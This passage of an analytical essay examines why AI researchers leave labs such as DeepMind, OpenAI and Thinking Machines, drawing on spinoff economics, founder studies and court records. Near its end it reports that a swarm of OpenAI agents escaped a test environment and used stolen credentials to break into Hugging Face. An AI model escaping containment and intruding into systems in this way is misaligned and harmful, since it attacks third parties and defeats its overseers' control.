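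### When a rival might be more careful

A researcher who is afraid of AI could sensibly move to a lab she considers more careful. This is the usual reply to people who cite a move to another lab as proof that a leaver was not really afraid. If she believes somebody will build very powerful AI whatever she does, she may want the most careful company to build it first, and could even do capabilities work for that reason. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as thinking roughly this way.

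A leaver may reasonably say that her new lab is more careful, but this explanation can justify a move to almost any lab, since someone will always be willing to call that lab the careful one. The explanation is more convincing if she criticised her old employer's safety work before she had the offer, or if she turned down more money from a lab she considered reckless. It is less convincing if she began praising the new employer only after signing the contract.

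The new employer's reputation also matters less than the job as evidence of motive. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic, where Leike had gone two years earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he went to the pretraining team, so his new job is capabilities work. Someone might choose that job because Anthropic is careful, but an observer could not infer that motive from the company's name.

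*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left Google DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that risk belief was a deciding motive for 20 of every 100 people who left DeepMind, and that half of those 20 chose Anthropic. Then 10 of the 25 who went to Anthropic were motivated by risk belief, and the other 15 came from the 80 who left for different reasons. Learning that someone moved from DeepMind to Anthropic should therefore raise the probability that risk belief was a deciding motive from 20% to 40%. Most of the people who moved to Anthropic in this example left for other reasons, even though those motivated by risk belief chose it at more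 than twice the rate of everyone else.

Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of rivals' cash offers, the chance of shares before a stock market listing, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Some also disliked the lab's turn from open-ended science towards products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab".

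#### Noam Shazeer and John Jumper

Two of DeepMind's best-known researchers left in the same week in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* gave no reason from either Jumper or Shazeer for his move, and the reputations of the two companies they joined aren't enough to show that Jumper moved for safety and Shazeer for speed. The article listed what top researchers generally weigh, including money, computing power, a lab's chance of leading the field and whether its leaders would use that power responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, so both could offer shares with more room to rise than Google's.

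Jumper's old team had also been breaking up. According to Nolan, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind since it was published, and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the lab had moved most of the original authors to other projects during the previous year. That would be reason enough for a protein scientist to look for another job. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. They may have wanted to keep working with him, so the three moves should not be counted as three separate judgements about which company is safer.

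Shazeer's case is similar. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his Character.AI team back, so he had recently held about as strong a position there as a researcher can. His move to OpenAI, another leading developer, suggests that he doesn't believe building advanced AI is wrong. Pay, influence and a preference for OpenAI's research could each explain the move equally well.

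### Four founders who left Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several colleagues, and four of her co-founders had left by July 2026. Their exits make a useful comparison because hardly any of the reporting on them mentions fear of AI.

#### Lilian Weng's health and her next job

When Lilian Weng left in July 2026, she said the strain of being a co-founder had harmed her health and that she was looking for a narrower role. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. According to Axios, the report said she would work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

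A role on one research problem at OpenAI is close to what readers of Weng's announcement should have expected, though some will think the second report shows that the first statement was insincere. Her complaint was about being a co-founder, a job that can include raising money, recruiting, settling quarrels and worrying about whether the company will survive. A researcher at a large lab can leave most of that to other people. She had also said that she wanted a more focused position, which describes another job rather than a rest.

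According to Axios, she did not say that she needed to stop working or that AI research had become too dangerous, either of which would have made the two facts conflict.

The short gap suggests that she had been talking to OpenAI before her announcement, so the offer may have been a deciding motive too. Perhaps she would have put up with the strain if no suitable job had been available, or ignored the offer if she had felt well. Both could be true, as with Ines's safety concerns and her friend's start-up. The reported job is evidence against her believing that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous to pursue at OpenAI, unless her part of it is to make it safer.

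#### Barret Zoph and Luke Metz

Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, and the two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Kahn and Goldman (2026) described both in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Murati told her staff that the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told her own staff that Zoph had said to Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct.

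If Simo's account is right, Zoph was already leaving. If Murati would have dismissed him anyway, his preferences influenced where he went but did not decide whether he stayed.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", but also mentioned frustration over the start-up's unclear product plans. Money could have been a reason to leave even though Zoph and Metz had shares in a company that was discussing a valuation of $50 billion. Thinking Machines had released only one product, and its shares could have ended up worthless, while Google and Meta were offering shares that some recruits could turn into cash within months.

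Zoph and Metz joined the product side of OpenAI, which Simo ran, and did not report to the company's head of research. That fits an interest in shipping products, though Kahn and Goldman also raised the possibility that Simo had hired them partly to disrupt a competitor's fundraising. Where leavers go depends on what the new employer wants as well as on what they want themselves.

Neither man stayed long. Metz went to Meta. Zoph left OpenAI for the second time in June, an exit Axios described as unexplained. In August he said he would become a vice president of research at Google DeepMind (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*). He had previously spent six years at Google. TNW's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reported that neither side had said what he would work on.

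#### Andrew Tulloch's move to Anthropic

Andrew Tulloch, another Thinking Machines co-founder, joined Meta in October 2025. Meta called the reported $1.5 billion offer to him "inaccurate and ridiculous". A Thinking Machines spokesperson cited "personal reasons" for his move, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. That explanation is too vague to show whether money was a factor.

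Early speculation that Andrew Tulloch was leaving Meta to start a company seems to have been wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that he was joining Anthropic. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* noted that neither company had confirmed the move and that his website still listed him at Meta.

Ynetnews relayed an argument that pay may not have been decisive if he went to Anthropic, because Anthropic has less money than Meta. That argument is weak, because a smaller company can offer one researcher more than a larger one, particularly in shares that people expect to rise. TNW had reported a month earlier that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry, and the company was about ten weeks from its stock market listing.

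InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would work on making model training more efficient and improving how models handle users' requests. This work makes AI cheaper and more capable. He could have moved because he was worried about AI and preferred a more careful employer, or because he believed Anthropic was the safest company to have in the lead, but the work itself is no particular evidence of either motive.

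But the models whose launch Tulloch waited for before leaving Meta were open source, according to Albergotti, so anyone can download their weights. Nobody can recall weights once they have spread, so a researcher who thought those models dangerous would have had good reason to leave before the launch. Tulloch may have stayed out of loyalty to his team or to finish the job. Either explanation makes it less likely that he left because of beliefs about AI risk. No outlet has reported him giving a reason.

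### Employees who start a competitor

If Tulloch had founded a company, observers would still have struggled to tell why he left, because people start companies out of principled disagreement as well as ambition. Economists have studied such companies since before AI labs existed. They call a company a spinoff when employees of an existing firm start it in the same industry.

Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, argued that such companies often begin when people at the top of a firm cannot agree on strategy. In their model, managers try to choose a strategy x as close as possible to the best one, θ, which none of them knows. The firm is worth

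A − (θ − x)²

so it loses value with the square of its error. The managers receive imperfect hints about θ, tell each other what they have learned and form their own estimates. The firm then follows a weighted average of those estimates, in which each manager's weight is her influence.

A manager whose estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ believes that the firm is wasting Δ² of value. If starting a company costs k, she leaves to start one as soon as

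Δ² ≥ k

Suppose a research director thinks the best strategy is 10 on some scale, all her colleagues think it is 4, and starting a company would mean a loss of 16 for her. If she has a quarter of the influence, the firm chooses 5.5. She measures her loss from staying as the square of the distance between the firm's strategy and hers, which is 4.5 squared, or 20.25. That is more than 16, so she leaves. With half the influence, she would have moved the firm to 7, seen a loss of 9 and stayed.

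If managers shared everything they knew and agreed on how reliable each person's information was, they would reach the same estimate and nobody would leave. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that in some firms one manager has better information than her colleagues, and they can't tell that she does. They give her information the same weight as anyone else's, while she gives it more, so they continue to disagree.

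The director has the same beliefs about strategy in both versions of the example, and only her influence differs. A real director in her position would probably ask for more power before leaving. Her colleagues might remember her as ambitious, while she might remember that she only wanted the company to do the right thing.

The cost of starting a company matters just as much. If that cost, k, fell from 16 to 8, the director would leave even with half the influence. Investors have made it much cheaper for famous AI researchers to start companies. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Nolan. When funding is that easy to get, a mild disagreement can be enough to make someone leave, so starting a company in 2026 is weaker evidence of a deep disagreement than it would have been when funding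 was scarcer.

Everyone in the model wants the firm to be valuable, and they disagree only about how to make it so. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may disagree with her colleagues about the goal itself. They could share all their information and still disagree, because she would accept a less valuable company in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

#### Cars, chips and lasers

The model assumes that disagreement causes spinoffs, so it can't rule out ambition as a cause. The evidence that disagreement causes spinoffs comes from case histories of American carmakers, semiconductor companies and laser companies in the working-paper version (Klepper and Thompson, 2009).

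Eight of nine leading car companies that began this way grew out of a dispute in the parent firm. Roy Chapin and Howard Coffin, the head of sales and the chief engineer at Olds Motor Works, proposed a new four-cylinder car and left in 1906 when the owners withdrew their support at the last minute. Three years later they helped to found Hudson to build another car Coffin had designed. Two such episodes in three years might mean that the people they worked with twice failed to recognise a good car, or that Chapin and Coffin liked running their own company.

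The histories of 13 leading semiconductor spinoffs in Silicon Valley are just as mixed. Five list a strategic disagreement, seven list a conflict with management, and one lists personal tensions. In two of the management conflicts, stock options were also a grievance. Charles Sporck, head of production at Fairchild Semiconductor, left to run National Semiconductor in 1967 because he was frustrated by a lack of recognition and his meagre options, and resented Fairchild's distant owner. It would be hard to say which of these reasons was decisive.

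Klepper and Thompson concluded that money surely played a part, but that people whose ideas the firm had rejected appeared to leave mainly to pursue them. But their histories rely partly on the founders' own accounts, and a founder would probably rather say that his employer rejected a brilliant idea than that he wanted to be rich. The cases also come from leading companies, and a founder whose rejected idea succeeded has a better story to tell than one whose idea failed.

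They also found that employees in several industries were more likely to start competitors around the time that another firm bought their employer, or after their employer changed chief executive. Ambitious employees could leave in any year, so the clustering suggests that changes in control cause many of these exits. Jeff Dean's departure from Google fits the pattern. He and his colleagues left to start Discovery Loop on the same afternoon that Demis Hassabis said he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind. But people can also leave after a reorganisation because they have lost rank, so the timing doesn't show that they disagreed about research.

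Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, pointed to many spinoffs whose founders wanted to continue an old idea that the parent firm was abandoning. This describes researchers who miss DeepMind as it was before ChatGPT better than the usual picture of founders as restless inventors does. It could also describe safety researchers who think their lab has given up its original mission, which is how the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic have often presented their decision.

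### Founders who choose between wealth and control

A founder's decisions about her company can be better evidence of her motives than the fact that she started one. Wasserman (2008) argued in *The founder's dilemma* that founders usually have to choose between being "rich" and being "king". Those who give up shares and authority to attract good colleagues and investors tend to build more valuable companies, but often lose the top job.

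Wasserman (2017) tested this in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, using survey data collected between 2005 and 2012 on 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most board seats. Each point was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation just before the company's latest round of investment. The relationship was strongest in companies at least three years old.

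If a start-up would be worth $1 billion when its founder kept neither kind of control, those averages put a similar company whose founder kept both at roughly $610 million to $690 million. But part of that gap may arise because founders of less promising companies keep control when they fail to attract investors who would have demanded it in return. Wasserman compared the same companies over time to reduce such problems, and he did not claim that the effect ran in only one direction.

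Wasserman studied founders' decisions instead of asking them what they wanted because, he noted, interviews reveal stated motives but researchers cannot establish a founder's true beliefs. He therefore recorded things like who sat on the board. Inferring motives from behaviour is also unreliable, because different motives can lead to the same decision.

Suppose a former safety researcher founds an AI company and refuses to give investors a majority on the board. Going by Wasserman's averages, she is probably giving up some wealth, which counts against money as her main motive. She may want control for its own sake, but she may also sincerely fear that investors would make her release models before they are safe. An observer could learn more about her motives if she gave outsiders with no shares the power to stop a dangerous release. That would reduce both her wealth and her authority, so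 an ambitious person would have little reason to do it unless it attracted staff or customers.

University Affairs' *The ‘Founder’s Dilemma’* objects that Wasserman's two categories, "rich" and "king", are too simple, because most founders its author has met in science and technology did not start companies for wealth or power. This objection is based on what founders say. Still, the categories leave no room for someone who wants control of a company to do one particular thing with it.

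### Telling disagreement from ambition

A lab could make two offers to a researcher who is about to found a rival. In the first, the lab adopts her strategy but puts a colleague in charge. In the second, she runs a large division but has to follow the lab's existing strategy. If she is leaving over strategy, she should accept the first offer, and if she wants to be in charge, she should accept the second. If she would reject both, she probably wants to run her own company and choose its strategy, and the question of which motive made her leave has no useful answer.

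Labs seldom make such clean offers, but real events sometimes come close. Chapin and Coffin stayed at Olds while the owners supported their car, which suggests that the car mattered to them. A researcher who argued for her plan inside the lab for a year and resigned after managers rejected it more plausibly left over strategy than one who first mentioned the disagreement when she met investors. The new company's products are also evidence. If its founders say they left because their old lab released models too quickly, but then release similar models just as quickly, their explanation is less believable.

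None of this works well when the only evidence is that someone resigned and started a company. The two motives also reinforce each other. People who are sure they know the right strategy tend to think they should be in charge, and wanting to be in charge gives people a reason to find fault with the current strategy. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after he left OpenAI, which fits either motive.

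### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

In February 2026, Zoph and Metz might have seemed to prefer OpenAI to Thinking Machines, the company they had helped found. By September, one was heading to Google and the other to Meta, though their reasons for leaving Thinking Machines had not changed. Either OpenAI had disappointed them, they had received better offers, or they had never intended to stay, and their later moves don't show which.

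The longer an observer waits, the more other causes affect what a leaver does, so the leaver's work becomes weaker evidence of why they left. Suppose that, soon after leaving, 60% of people moved by risk belief work on AI safety, compared with 20% of other leavers. Safety work then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises the probability that risk belief moved someone to leave from 20% to 43%. Three years later, suppose half of each group have changed jobs for unrelated reasons, and 40% of those job changers in each group now work on safety. The overall shares become 50% and 30%, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and safety work raises the probability from 20% to only 29%.

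Some of the new causes are changes of belief. Coxon resigned from Anthropic only a few months after choosing to work there. That choice would have suggested he was comfortable with the work, and he may have been at the time. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a lab out of fear and returns two years later may have read better test results in between, so her return does not show that she was pretending when she left.

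Another cause is the pressure that comes with the new position. A founder who promised to develop AI slowly still has to pay her staff, and her investors may want a product. She may also no longer be in charge. *Do You Want To Be Rich* (2016), which introduces a talk by Wasserman, reports that almost half of founding chief executives have lost the job within four years, and that boards and investors forced out three-quarters of those. If a company founded on safety later starts racing its competitors, its founder may have changed her mind, given in to the pressure or been overruled.

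A leaver's next job is most useful as evidence of why she left if she had already chosen it when she resigned. Simo said that OpenAI's hiring of Zoph and his colleagues had been "in the works for several weeks", so those jobs could have influenced their decisions to leave. A job found six months after resigning could not have, unless the leaver had been counting on finding something like it.

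## Private records and conflicting testimony

Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave different accounts of whether Barret Zoph quit or Mira Murati fired him. A dated message between the two would do more to settle the question than another statement from either company. Outsiders rarely see such messages, but lawsuits and leaks have exposed many from OpenAI's early years that concern some of the most disputed exits in the industry.

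### Why a private record can outweigh a public statement

A resignation letter can win its author praise, donations or a job, so she has a reason to make her motives look better than they are. She has little reason to do that in a diary unless she expects someone to publish it. In an email to a close colleague, she may want to persuade or flatter the recipient, but she can't easily lie about events they both saw.

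Private records also have dates. Suppose a researcher writes in March that a safety test frightened her, receives a job offer in June and resigns in July. She can't have invented the fear in March to justify taking a job she was offered in June. Her memory of March will be less reliable by the time a reporter asks about it.

Sworn evidence has other advantages. In American civil cases, lawyers question witnesses under oath in a deposition before the trial, and often again in front of a jury. Lying about anything important is a crime, and the other side can produce an old email that contradicts the witness. These checks work best on events, such as who attended a meeting, and badly on motives, because a prosecutor could hardly prove that someone misdescribed his own reasons.

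### How an accurate record can mislead

Each side in such a case must give the other relevant documents, and each then shows the court the passages that help it. A genuine quotation can therefore still give the wrong impression.

Suppose a founder's diary has 300 entries. If he cares mainly about his mission, one entry in 200 contains a line that sounds greedy, and if he cares mainly about money, one in 20 does. Finding such a line in an entry picked at random gives a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises a 20% suspicion of greed to 71%. But a lawyer reads every entry and looks for the worst. A mission-minded founder's diary has a 78% chance of containing at least one greedy line, and a money-minded founder's almost certainly contains one. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3, which raises the suspicion from 20% to 24%.

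The opposing lawyers can correct some of this by publishing the rest of the page. But neither side has a reason to publish passages that help neither case, which in a contract dispute could include most of what people wrote about the dangers of AI.

Another problem with interviews is that people describe old events knowing how things turned out. In 2016 Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued with two friends about whether to tell the public how fast AI might advance. The friends were Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropic organisation. Brockman wanted to inform all Americans, while Amodei thought it better to tell the government first about sensitive matters. Years later, after Amodei had become a competitor, Brockman came to think the argument had shown a core difference between the two companies. He may be right, but Amodei joined OpenAI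 within months of the argument, so it can't have seemed decisive to him then.

Such bias is harder to correct for when the source is anonymous. Readers would discount a story about Amodei's ego if they knew it came from a rival's executive, and give it more weight if they knew it came from one of his friends.

### The split that created Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI, and the next year they founded Anthropic. Amodei has usually explained the split as a disagreement about how to build powerful AI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied leaving because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he opposed selling AI products. He said his group wanted to develop AI cautiously and honestly, and that it was more productive to leave with people he trusted than to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

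Some short histories of Anthropic give safety as the only reason its founders left OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* calls this the official narrative. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote in a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also published, that the founders left over safety concerns but also because of personal wounds over power and credit.

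#### Disputes about AI

The clearest dispute about the technology began in the autumn of 2017. An adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and the US government coordinate with each other, and perhaps eventually help countries do the same. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

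He stayed for three more years, so the proposal alone was not enough to make him leave. It may still have contributed, much as Ines's safety concerns did before her friend offered her a start-up. "Treason" is also an accusation of disloyalty to a country. Like an objection to military contracts, it reflects a belief about AI risk only if Amodei also feared a catastrophe. That is plausible, but it is not quite what Hagey and Jin reported.

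The other main evidence is a memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. He distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, and he put OpenAI among the market companies.

The memo is more informative than an interview from 2026 because Amodei wrote it before Anthropic had a brand to protect. But he was already leaving and may have wanted to persuade colleagues to join him. A similar memo from 2018, when he had no new company to recruit for, would be better evidence of why he left.

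#### Disputes about people

The article describes many more quarrels over rank and recognition, which can arise without any fear of AI. In 2018 Amodei was angry that Brockman and Sam Altman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. He told people that Altman played down his role. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had.

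In 2019, Amodei asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed. In an email to the board that November, Altman promised that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman also wrote that Amodei had promised not to denigrate other people's projects. The email is stronger evidence than a remembered conversation. It shows that status mattered enough to put before the board, though it gives only Altman's account of the bargain.

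Brockman's role caused some of the worst fights. He wanted to join the project that produced the GPT language models, and Dario Amodei wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario said in a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which left Radford mortified. In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review each other. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she answered him point by point.

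Altman also accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela then called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman denied having named her, according to Hagey and Jin.

#### What might have kept Amodei

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei reportedly said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. His reported answer is about as close as the published accounts come to meeting the deciding-motive test, because it includes what he said would have to change.

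Neither condition concerned a safety test, a slower release or a larger research budget. On this evidence, control and Amodei's conflict with Brockman were probably deciding motives. But OpenAI was a non-profit whose board was supposed to protect its mission, so someone who thought Altman would mishandle AGI might well have asked to report to the board instead of to him. Amodei may also have named conditions he knew Altman would refuse, as a way of saying no.

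The reporting probably overstates the personal quarrels. People remember a shouting match for years, but a colleague's steady worry about AI gives them few stories to tell a journalist. The number of anecdotes about each motive is therefore a poor guide to how much it mattered.

The sources had interests too. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and people close to their leaders, while both companies were heading for stock market listings. Stories about Amodei's vanity suit OpenAI, and the story about selling AGI to nuclear powers suits Anthropic. The article contains both, which suggests that neither camp controlled it. The Decoder concluded from the same reporting that plenty of evidence supported the safety explanation and that the conflict went beyond ideology.

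The Amodeis' quarrels also can't explain why everyone else left. A junior researcher who followed them had probably never competed with Brockman for a meeting with a former president. He may have shared their beliefs about AI risk, wanted to keep working with his team, or wanted to join a start-up early. Each of Anthropic's founders had their own reasons for starting it, and most of the detailed reporting is about two founders.

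### Distrust of a leader

Some of the material doesn't fit either side. In early 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He soon learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei thought this conflicted with the promise.

Amodei could have resented this simply because he felt cheated, but distrust that begins with a personal grievance can also be a belief about risk. Suppose a lab's plan for a dangerous model is that its chief executive will cancel the launch if the model fails a safety test. An employee used to think he was 90% likely to keep that promise, but after catching him breaking another one, she thinks it is 50%. She now sees a 50% chance that he would launch the model after a failed test, up from 10%, although the technology is no more dangerous than before.

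Amodei made a similar argument in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. He said that the leaders of an AI company must be trustworthy and sincere, and that people who work for a dishonest leader contribute to something bad. The argument is reasonable, but anyone who dislikes a chief executive can also use it to describe that dislike as a safety concern.

One way to separate personal grievance from worry about a leader's decisions is to imagine the same conduct at a furniture company. Being left out of an important meeting would hurt just as much there. A chief executive's broken promise would still be annoying, but an employee would have less reason to resign over what it implied about his next decision. Another way is to ask what would satisfy the employee. Someone who wants an independent body to check the leader's decisions is probably worried about them, while someone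 who would be satisfied with a promotion probably isn't. Amodei's reported demand to answer directly to the board could have served as a check on the leader or as a promotion.

### Elon Musk's exit from OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was at first its main funder. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced that he was leaving to avoid a possible conflict of interest as Tesla, his car company, did more work on AI.

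There was some truth in that. Tesla was developing AI for self-driving cars, and in 2017 it had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI. But emails that OpenAI published in 2024, after Musk sued, show that the founders had also been fighting over control. They had discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and according to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

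In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI, and that this was dangerous whatever Musk now intended. He asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with it as a non-profit.

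In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control of OpenAI, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging the organisation into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board. A merger with Tesla would have removed the conflict of interest and put him in charge, so it is hard to believe he would still have left if they had accepted. Losing the argument over control was therefore very likely a deciding motive. The announced reason was incomplete, like the official reasons in Campion's study of university staff.

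The emails don't show why Musk wanted control of OpenAI. He often said that he feared what Google would do with advanced AI, and he told the other founders that OpenAI had little chance against Google without far more money. He might have wanted to run OpenAI because of that fear, or because he likes running companies. Sutskever's email shows that Musk's opponents also cited AI risk, so both sides could have been sincere about the danger and disagreed about whom to trust with the technology.

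Musk says he gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, a period that includes two years after he left the board. This fits the announcement's promise that he would continue to donate, and is weak evidence against the idea that he left abruptly in anger.

#### Brockman's journal

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the non-profit mission. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, was also a defendant, and the case made entries from his private journal public. In a 2017 entry, he wrote that it was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him.

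Musk's lawyers used these lines to argue that the other founders had wanted a for-profit company while letting him think otherwise. OpenAI answered by publishing longer passages and accusing the lawyers of quoting out of context. Both sides chose passages from the same journal, so the arithmetic of the 300 entries applies. The sentence about a billion dollars shows that Brockman thought about getting rich, but not how often he did or whether he would have acted differently for less money.

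The journal is better evidence of the motives of the people Musk left behind than of his own. But it suggests that at least one colleague wanted him to leave, so his exit may have been less voluntary than the announcement implied.

#### The trial

Musk testified for three days in April 2026. He said the other founders had duped him, and he warned that AI could kill everyone. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cut short his testimony about that danger and ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The ruling was reasonable in a case about charitable commitments, but it left the lawyers little reason to test his beliefs about AI risk, which matter most for judging why he left.

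Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk never told him Microsoft's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment. This is evidence that the deal troubled Musk less than he later claimed, but it is weak because he had complained publicly in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

The witnesses also had a great deal at stake. Musk owned a rival AI company, xAI, and Brockman was defending himself and his employer. A 2018 email is better evidence of either man's reasons than his testimony eight years later under questioning from his own lawyer.

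On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore did not decide whether the defendants had broken a promise or what had motivated anyone. A ruling on the promises would not have settled the question of motives either, because a person can leave for selfish reasons and still be the victim of a broken agreement.

### Ilya Sutskever's memo, exit and new company

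In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then included Sutskever, fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Many people assumed Sutskever had acted out of fear of AI, and some speculated that he had seen a frightening breakthrough. In October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath.

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. This is strong evidence against a sudden breakthrough as the cause of the removal. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo at the request of three independent directors, and opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

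Sutskever admitted that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. The admission weakens the memo as evidence of what Altman did but hardly affects its value as evidence of what Sutskever believed. Because the admission embarrassed him, it also makes the rest of his testimony more credible.

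The complaint he described was mostly about honesty and management, but one reported example shows why those are hard to separate from safety. According to *The Optimist*, Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip a review by the company's joint safety board. The top lawyer told her he had not said that. If that account is right, the alleged falsehood was about a safety procedure.

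OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The Decoder reports that the investigation cleared Altman. In its published summary, OpenAI said the board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI presented these as alternatives, although a director could distrust Altman because of how he dealt with safety reviews. OpenAI chose what to publish and did not release the full report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators separated distrust from safety concerns.

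Sutskever's behaviour after Altman's dismissal is hard to explain by any one motive. Within days he said he deeply regretted his part in it and signed a letter from employees demanding Altman's return. He also testified that he was very unhappy that other directors considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend. If his only aim had been to reduce AI risk, he might have liked the idea of handing OpenAI to people who had left it over safety. But he may have thought Anthropic was no safer, and he had spent eight years building OpenAI and clearly didn't want it to fall apart.

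When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. This is hard to reconcile with his memo from six months earlier, in which he called Altman a habitual liar. The private memo is probably the better guide to what he thought of Altman, because OpenAI's standard exit paperwork still included the non-disparagement clause when he resigned, though he may have changed his mind.

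In the deposition, he said more plainly that he had left because he had a big new vision that seemed better suited to a new company. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that the company's structure would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

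That plan fits a belief that OpenAI had let products crowd out safety. It also fits a scientist who had lost a power struggle and wanted to choose his own research. It rules out the belief that nobody should build superintelligence. According to his testimony, the new vision was at least one of his reasons for leaving. He did not say under oath that fear of catastrophe had made him leave, though a witness answering a lawyer's short question needn't list every reason he had.

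When he testified, he still held a stake in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to protect its reputation, but he also ran a competitor and so had a reason to damage it. These conflicting financial interests make it harder to guess which way he would have slanted his answers.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Because they did not choose to leave, the disputed motive is the company's. Applying the deciding-motive test to OpenAI means asking whether it would have dismissed them for the same conduct if they had not raised safety concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

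In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

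#### OpenAI's account

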